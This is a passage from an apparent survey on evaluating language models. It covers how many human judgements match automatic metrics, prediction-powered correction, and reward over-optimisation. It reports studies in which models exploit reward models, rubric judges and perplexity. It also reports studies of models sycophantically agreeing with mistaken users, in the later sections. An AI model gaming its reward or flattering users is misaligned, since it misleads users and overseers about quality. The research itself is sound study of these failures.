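Here σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings. A metric costs almost nothing to run, so a developer can apply it to thousands of outputs until its average score barely changes. But that average may still rank the wrong system higher, and scoring more outputs won't correct the error.

To see how much sample size matters, suppose people rate translations from 0 to 100, single ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and system A is truly 2 points better than system B.

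| Judgements per system | Standard error of the gap | Chance that B gets the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.1 | 39% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.6% |

A metric that picks the better system on 87% of such pairs beats the average of the human judgements until there are about 400 judgements per system.

Small samples of preference judgements can also favour the worse model. If people truly prefer model A's answers 55% of the time, a test with 100 comparisons will favour model B about 16% of the time, and one with 400 comparisons about 2% of the time. With the same 55% preference, a test with 120 comparisons, the size of Chang and colleagues' human evaluation of BLEU training, would show a significant difference only about one time in five.

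### Results for translation and summarisation

Wei and Jia measured both kinds of error using existing ratings. Their translation data came from the WMT contests of 2016 to 2019 and covered 261 systems that translated into English, which gave 1,324 pairs of systems. Each system had between about 1,300 and 5,600 human judgements. The summarisation data covered 17 systems, or 136 pairs, with three expert ratings for each of 100 summaries per system.

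Nobody can repeat such large evaluations thousands of times, so Wei and Jia simulated repetitions by drawing new samples from the ratings already collected. They counted how often a metric and a simulated human evaluation disagreed about the better system, and split this observed error into three parts:

observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

- Noise is how often the human sample itself picks the worse system.
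- Bias is 1 if the metric's usual verdict on the pair is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- Variance is how often the metric's verdict on a new sample of texts differs from its usual one.

The multiplier c₁ is 1 when the usual verdict is right and −1 when it is wrong, because departing from a wrong verdict is an improvement. The other multiplier, c₀, is 2p − 1, where p is the chance that the metric picks the truly better system. Noisy human labels make good metrics look worse than they are and bad ones look better. If the human sample is wrong about some pair 10% of the time, a metric that is always right about that pair will seem wrong 10% of the time, and one that is always wrong will seem wrong only 90% of the time.

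These are the averages over all pairs, in percentage points:

| Task | Judge | Observed error | Noise part | Bias | Variance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Human sample | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Translation | chrF | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| Translation | BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Summarisation | Human sample | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
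| Summarisation | ROUGE | 29.6 | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| Summarisation | BERTScore | 33.0 | −0.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |

BERTScore uses embeddings from a language model to compare the words of an output and a reference by their meaning in context. Nearly all of each metric's error is bias, so running the metrics on more text would hardly reduce it.

With the full set of WMT judgements, human evaluation was more accurate than every metric, with a true error of 4.7% against 8.6% for BERTScore. But BERTScore was as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system, and more accurate than a smaller one. BLEU and chrF have more bias, so human evaluation needs fewer judgements to beat them.

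Better raters need fewer judgements to match a metric, but even a perfect rater needs some. Wei and Jia calculated the results for a perfect rater, who always gives an output the average score that people would give it. This rater's sample average still varies because some of a system's translations are better than others. In the 2019 data, single ratings had a standard deviation of 28.8. Disagreement over the same translation contributed 21.4 and real differences between translations contributed 19.3 (these combine by adding their squares). One judgement from a perfect rater was therefore as informative as about 2.2 ordinary ones. Across all four years, the perfect rater needed 300 judgements per system to match BERTScore.

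In summarisation, no metric came close to the experts at any number of judgements. ROUGE scored the wrong system higher in 29% of pairs (22% according to the paper's appendix), even with up to 11 references per article. Weak single references may explain much of ROUGE's failure on Reddit posts, but they are a less likely explanation here. The evidence is narrow because all 136 pairs involve the same 17 systems and the version of ROUGE tested counts only four-word sequences.

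The metrics' advantage in translation comes from averaging over many outputs, so it doesn't make BLEU a better training signal for RLHF.

### Close pairs

The hypothetical metric that was right 87% of the time resembles BLEU. BLEU has a bias of 12.7%, so with unlimited text it would pick the better system on about 87% of the WMT pairs. But that average includes many easy pairs, so BLEU's accuracy on a 2-point gap is probably much lower.

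Suppose the true gaps between systems follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the metric, rescaled to the same units, estimates each gap with an error whose standard deviation is 4.3 points. The metric would then pick the better system in about 87% of pairs overall and 99% of pairs with a 10-point gap, but only 68% of pairs with a 2-point gap. With ratings as noisy as those in the first example, people would need about 67 judgements per system, instead of 400, to match the metric's accuracy.

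Wei and Jia argue that metrics are most useful for close pairs, where human evaluation is little better than chance. They found that BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference on more than half of the pairs where human ratings did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a significant difference in scores shows that the metric would probably rank the pair the same way on new texts, but a biased metric can consistently rank a pair wrongly. In the invented example, the break-even point is the same for large and small gaps, because people and the metric both become less accurate as the gap shrinks.

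Anyone planning a human evaluation can estimate how many judgements it needs. To detect a gap of δ, the number per system is:

n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 1.64 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting a real gap. With σ = 25, the number of judgements needed per system quadruples each time the gap halves, from about 1,000 for a 4-point gap to 4,100 for 2 points and 16,200 for 1 point. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a 1-point gap in the WMT data would take at least 10,000 judgements even from a perfect rater. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

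The formula assumes that raters judge the two systems on different texts. Using the same texts for both requires fewer judgements, because a difficult text tends to lower both scores and its difficulty cancels out in the difference. If the two systems' scores on the same text have a correlation of 0.5, half as many judgements are needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on six WMT datasets. Using different texts increased the variance of the estimated gap by an average of between 16% and 181%, depending on the dataset.

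### Combining people and metrics

A developer doesn't have to choose between a noisy human average and a biased metric. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used human judgements on a few outputs to correct a metric run on many. Statisticians later developed the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference, and Gao and colleagues apply it to the comparison of two systems:

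1. Run the metric on both systems' outputs for a large set of texts.
2. Have people rate both systems' outputs for a small random sample of those texts.
3. Start from the average human gap in the sample, and adjust it if the metric indicates that the sample was unusually kind to one system.

In symbols, d is the human score for A minus the human score for B on the same text, and f is the same difference in metric scores:

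estimated gap = average d (rated texts) + λ × [average f (unrated texts) − average f (rated texts)]

Suppose people rate 100 texts out of 10,000 and put A ahead by 6 points. The metric puts A ahead by 5 points on those 100 texts, but by only 1 point on the other 9,900. The rated texts seem to suit A better than the rest do. If the metric's correction is given a weight λ of 0.5, the estimate of A's lead falls to 6 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 4 points.

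The metric's bias cancels because the formula uses only the difference between two metric averages. If the metric gave each of A's outputs 10 extra points, both averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would stay at 4.

The setting λ controls how much the metric counts. With L rated and U unrated texts, its best value is:

λ = Cov(d, f) ÷ [(1 + L/U) × Var(f)]

If the metric's differences are unrelated to people's, λ is 0 and the estimate is simply the human average. With the best λ, the share of human judgements saved at the same precision is:

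saving = r² × U/(L + U)

Here r is the correlation between d and f. When there are far more unrated texts than rated ones, the fraction of judgements saved is close to r². A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the judgements, 0.5 saves 25%, and 0.71 saves about half. A metric that tends to rank texts in the opposite order to people can also save judgements, because r² is still positive and λ becomes negative.

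Chaganty and colleagues estimated the average quality of one system at a time. Their version of the formula separates the metric's weakness from the raters' noise:

saving = ρ² ÷ (1 + γ)

In this formula, ρ is the metric's correlation with the average judgement of many raters, and γ is the variance from rater disagreement divided by the variance in true quality. For the overall quality of news summaries, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric would have saved only half the judgements. The researchers proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee a larger saving from the same metric without further assumptions.

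The researchers collected about 10,000 judgements of news summaries and of answers to questions. Combining these with metrics such as ROUGE and a measure of sentence similarity reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%. When workers edited each summary to improve it, instead of rating it, and the researchers counted the changes, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. At that level, a metric with the same correlation saves about 50% more judgements. However, an edited summary cost about $0.40 and a rated one $0.15, so editing isn't necessarily the cheaper way to reach a given precision.

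### Savings with newer metrics

Metrics have improved a great deal since 2018, but the savings remain modest. Gao and colleagues averaged r² over every pair of systems in each of their six datasets:

| Dataset | Best metric | Judgements saved | Saved with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
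| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

In the best case, an evaluation that needs 2,000 judgements could use about 1,630 instead. BLEU saves almost none. A dummy metric that assigned random scores, included in the two 2023 datasets, saved 0.1%.

The figures are low partly because metrics are worse at predicting the difference between two translations than the quality of either one. For Czech–Ukrainian, the average correlation across all metrics was 0.43 for single translations and 0.25 for differences. A metric can do fairly well on single translations partly by giving lower scores to translations of difficult texts, which doesn't help when both systems translate the same text.

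A metric that ranks systems well may still save few human judgements. The model judge GEMBA-MQM came third of 35 metrics at ranking the Japanese–English systems, but it saved only 6.2% of judgements, which placed it 16th.

The method also works with preference judgements. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 as a second judge to help estimate one model's win rate from human votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). GPT-5.2 matched the human choice in 68% of comparisons. If votes split evenly and the judge errs equally often in both directions, an agreement rate of *a* reduces the number of human votes needed by up to (2*a* − 1)², which is about 13% here. Halving the number of votes would require 85% agreement, well above the roughly 72% that two people reach when comparing summaries.

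Small savings can still be worthwhile, and the combined method is much safer than relying on the metric alone. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeatedly sampling from data in which every text had a known human score. They computed 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true gap 95% of the time. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a related model judge, were very narrow and contained the true gap about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

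The combined method can be unreliable when people have rated very few texts, because it estimates both λ and the remaining error from the same few ratings. In simulations with 20 rated texts and two equally good systems, the standard test wrongly favoured one system up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random to see how large a gap chance alone can produce, kept the rate near 5%.

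Most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't affect what people are asked to judge. But a site that collects votes may show more comparisons between models that seem close. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built from such votes, and its error estimates remain valid even if the assumed model of people's preferences is wrong.

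### What "unbiased" assumes

Human raters are unbiased in this analysis by definition, because it defines true quality as the raters' long-run average. Wei and Jia acknowledge that a different group of raters, or a different question, can produce a different ranking. The WMT raters, a mix of crowdworkers and researchers, judged how well a translation expressed the meaning of a reference. An earlier contest had also asked about grammar, and the two questions produced different rankings of the systems. In the summarisation data, crowdworkers and experts agreed little about which systems were better.

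Whether human raters count as biased depends on whose judgements define quality. Wei and Jia cite a 2021 study in which metrics agreed with professional linguists about translation systems more closely than crowdworkers did. If the linguists' average defines quality, the crowdworkers are biased as well as noisy.

With such a bias, collecting more ratings makes the wrong choice more likely. Suppose that, averaged over many ratings, linguists would put system A 2 points ahead, while crowdworkers would put system B 1 point ahead. With the same rating noise as in the first example, B would come out ahead 61% of the time with 100 crowd judgements per system, and 90% of the time with 2,000. Combining those judgements with a metric would also favour B, since the method corrects the metric towards the crowdworkers' average.

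## What happens when a score is optimised too far

An agreement rate measures how well a scorer does on the outputs a system already produces. Training the system against the scorer, or using the scorer to select outputs, shifts the outputs towards those that score highly, including some that the scorer overrates. Beyond some point, the score can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

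### Why agreement measured beforehand settles so little

Suppose a scorer ranks outputs exactly as people do, with one exception. One output in 1,000 has a flaw that people dislike but that always gets the top score. A random pair contains such an output about 0.2% of the time, so the scorer agrees with people on at least 99.8% of pairs, and no ordinary test would find the problem. Best-of-N, however, selects a flawed output whenever at least one of the N has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N:

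| N | Chance that the selected output is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6% |
| 512 | 40% |
| 2,048 | 87% |

Reinforcement learning can go further, because it can teach a model to put the flaw into almost everything it writes.

Purely random errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error, both following bell curves. With everything measured from its average, an output's expected quality is:

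expected quality = score × Var(quality) ÷ [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality and error vary equally, an output that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better output on average, however long the search. Quality falls only if the errors are of another kind. For example, a reward model may learn to reward length because longer answers are better throughout its training data. Optimising against that model then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and at those lengths, adding more no longer helps.

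### Reward models

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of models to summarise Reddit posts, using an earlier version of their reward model and progressively weaker KL penalties. Raters then compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation continued, raters' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with those preferences.

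The most extreme model in this experiment had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised baseline. Spread over a 48-token summary, that makes each token about 180 times as likely as under the baseline, compared with about 1.3 times as likely for the team's final large model.

Human judgements are too expensive to map such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

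If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. The first term describes the initial improvement, and the second describes the damage, which grows faster. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

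This example uses invented best-of-N coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve. The KL divergence comes from the usual best-of-N formula.

| N | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = 2, or about 148 samples. Drawing 60,000 samples would give worse results than drawing 10.

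The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data reached higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same reward model brought a smaller gain, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence.

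One example in the paper, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how erratic the search can be on a single request. It also shows the experiment's main weakness.

| N | Selected answer | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a long description | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, with a long description | 0.95 | 0.55 |

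In this example, the correct answer is "a sponge". The small reward model preferred "a tornado". The gold model correctly marked that answer down, but it also scored "a pothole" above "a sponge". The curves therefore show how one model's score diverges from another's, and people's judgements might diverge from the small model's score sooner or later than the gold model's do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same general pattern in DPO and similar methods, even though they do not use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

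Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the best result that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 samples. This peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By this rule, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 brings half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

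The fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation, and the pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. A model again scored quality, so nobody has yet shown that human preferences follow the same rule.

### Translation metrics

Overlap metrics also fail when optimised too far, as the best-of-N test of ROUGE and Google's training on BLEU showed. Learned metrics and model judges agree with people much better, but their scores differed strikingly from human judgements in the 2025 WMT contest.

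The contest first ranked systems automatically. For most language pairs, it averaged five scores, from three learned metrics and two versions of the model judge GEMBA. Tencent's system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. In the human evaluation, it tied for first in only two, English–Korean and English–Italian (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The table gives results for four language pairs in which systems translated from English and raters scored the translations from 0 to 100. The ranks count the human translation as a contestant, and a range of ranks means that the differences were not statistically significant.

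| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Its score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human rank | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 2–4 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 4 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained by reinforcement learning on two scores. One came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the automatic ranking, and the other came from GEMBA running on a different language model. Kocmi and colleagues say this training may explain the discrepancy. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics for training or for choosing among translations.

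The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody evaluated a version of the system without this training. The training may have made the system's translations worse, or improved them less than the scores implied. A smaller improvement seems more likely for Czech and Russian, where people ranked the system second. The Arabic result probably has a separate cause, since many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, an error that automatic scorers tend to miss in any system's output.

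### Perplexity

A scorer can also fail without any training. Researchers often evaluate diffusion language models, which refine many words of a text at once instead of writing from left to right, by generative perplexity. A second language model, usually GPT-2, calculates how predictable the generated text is. If R(x) is the probability it gives to a text x of L tokens, then:

perplexity = e^(−log R(x) ÷ L)

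A perplexity of 20 means the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 20, and lower is supposed to be better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built four simple programs to exploit this. One repeats a list of the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, in order of frequency, until it reaches 1,024 tokens. The output begins with punctuation and words such as "the", "to" and "of", makes no sense, and is identical every time.

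This program got a perplexity of 19.6, second among 16 generators and very close to the best trained model's 19.3. Probably GPT-2 found the second and third passes through the list easy to predict. When the model judge Nemotron compared texts in pairs, the program came last. Three of four model judges put all four programs below every trained model. (People compared only the trained models and real text.)

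The average log-perplexity of a generator's texts has two components, the variety of the texts and their distance from what GPT-2 would write. Reducing either improves the score. A generator therefore gets the best possible score by always writing the text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability, and this score is better than that of GPT-2's own normal output. Franca and Tong point out that any judge that marks texts one at a time has a version of this weakness. A generator can maximise its average mark by repeating its highest-scoring text, and human raters would not notice unless they saw several outputs together.

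### Rubrics

Dividing quality into explicit criteria makes a reward easier to inspect, but models can still exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. A training judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

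Before training, the weaker of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a three-member panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, despite the 83% agreement before training, and from 63% to 75% in science.

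In about a third of the errors, the judge marked a criterion with several requirements as met when the answer satisfied only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for a dose and a warning when the answer gave only the dose. In the rest, the judge credited something the answer never stated or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields and made about a seventh as many of these errors. The share of false credits stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

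Even correct marking did not guarantee better answers. When a panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the version from before this training on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so adding material was the easiest way to raise the score. Because all these judges were models, the size of the loss for human readers is uncertain.

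### How soon each scorer breaks

No experiment has tested every kind of scorer under the same optimisation pressure. The fairest comparison is the best-of-N test on Reddit summaries, where quality peaked sooner when summaries were selected by ROUGE than by the reward models. The rubric experiment is also well controlled, and the judge that agreed less with the panel failed sooner. Perplexity may be the easiest to exploit, since a list of common words is enough to score well. WMT compared finished systems, so its results don't show how far a metric can be optimised before it fails.

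KL divergences from different experiments are not directly comparable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The type of flaw matters as well as the type of scorer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a rubric judge by having it give a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and recorded when it began to exploit the bonus.

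The model began exploiting the bonus in six of eight settings, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting favoured words at step 116, format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It tended to exploit features sooner when they were already more common in good answers early in training, probably because ordinary training reinforced them along with the good answers. In the other two settings the model never began exploiting the bonus, perhaps because the feature was too rare for the model to discover. A training run may therefore look healthy only because the model has not yet found the flaw.

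Exploiting the bonus usually made the model perform worse. On HealthBench, for example, the model scored 42.8 before any training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

### Defences

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but it may do little more than stop training early. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the penalty made the model settle sooner but did not change the gold score at a given distance from the model's starting point. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

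Stopping early works only if developers know when to stop, and they cannot tell that from the training reward. In the rubric experiment, the weak judge's scores peaked around the end of training, long after the panel's. Mahmoud and colleagues turned to the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, so it could replace an expensive panel for deciding when to stop.

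Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting the limit in advance. In their mathematical model, the gain in quality can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit. The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

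Fresh human comparisons attack the problem more directly, because raters can mark down whatever the model has learned to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model on data that included about 8,700 comparisons between summaries from models trained by reinforcement learning against the previous one. They did not measure how much this helped. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the gold score becomes:

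R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd. The researchers had not tested this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Combining several scorers should help when their errors differ, because a bad output then scores well only if all of them overrate it. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of these papers, from 2023, Eisenstein and others write that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. This defence was also limited in the WMT ranking, where the organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce bias towards systems that use metrics to choose among translations, but some teams had trained on GEMBA itself. Averaging five scorers gives little protection against a system trained on metrics closely related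 to several of them.

The last defence is to have people evaluate the finished system, using a measure that played no part in training or selection. At WMT this changed the winner in most language pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group in 14 of 16. This kind of evaluation can't prevent over-optimisation, but it can reveal it before anyone relies on the score. It catches only the faults that raters can see, and training on human preferences may have made a model's faults harder to see.

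## Where human preferences mislead

Human raters also make systematic errors, although their judgement is the standard in most of the evidence so far. Raters tend to favour long or confident answers, and they sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with the user to one that is correct.

### Length and formatting

Models usually write longer answers after RLHF. On Reddit summaries, length accounted for about a third of the RLHF model's advantage over its supervised baseline. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that length mattered even more on some other tasks. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on human comparisons from WebGPT, upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences about conversations.

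The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide. They then measured how much the reward rose within each group, since a rise there can't come from longer answers. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

The target length was between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the task. A group of language models imitating human raters then compared each trained model with the supervised baseline.

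| Task | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after RLHF | Win rate after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The reward models therefore added little that a length target couldn't provide, at least according to judges that may themselves be biased towards length. But training towards a length target must have changed more than the length of the answers, perhaps because the KL penalty discouraged padding them with repetition. On WebGPT questions, the model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens per answer, about half as many as the RLHF model. Picking the longest of eight baseline answers gave more tokens, 141, but won only 48% of the time.

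Singhal and colleagues traced length bias mainly to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Another change to the reward model's training roughly halved the correlation between reward and length on the same task without reducing accuracy, so accuracy does not depend entirely on length.

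Chatbot Arena's public votes show a similar preference. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula that turns votes into a ranking. For length alone, the new formula is:

P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γz)

Here, s is a model's strength, γ measures how much voters care about length, and z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. If γ were 1, a model whose answer was three times as long as an equally strong rival's would win 62% of the time. The full version also has terms for headings, bold text and lists.

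Length had by far the largest effect. Once the formula accounted for style, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. As with the Reddit summaries, a correction for length can be too large, because a longer answer may also be better.

Tone also matters. In 2025 the site, now called Arena, used a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for an insult.

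LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the influence of style was fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Arena's *FAQ* says that its scoring still includes style control. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two new biases in votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its scoring formula for each bias, but the changelog doesn't give their sizes.

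### Confidence

A confident tone can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously, as if they knew little about the topic, or with authority. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked each output for factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully marked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rate.

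| Tone | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' figures appear to come from only 50 to 60 outputs per tone, so the rise in their error count with assertiveness could be due to chance. But the crowdworkers reported errors in about 2% of assertive outputs and the researchers found them in about 25%, a gap too large to be chance.

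Factual errors also had little effect on overall scores. In an earlier part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs and another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters' general impression of an output also affected their judgement of its facts. When the researchers showed an output beside a request it wasn't written for, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, although its facts hadn't changed.

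More assertive outputs got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar scores. This is only weak evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, since the models differed in many other ways.

### Agreement with the user

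Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

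To test whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

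A second test used two responses to each of 266 misconceptions. One corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed. To make the agreeing response persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for the harder misconceptions.

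The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing response higher than the correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing response higher for 95% of all misconceptions. When this reward model was used to select the best of 4,096 responses, about 75% of the selected answers to the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

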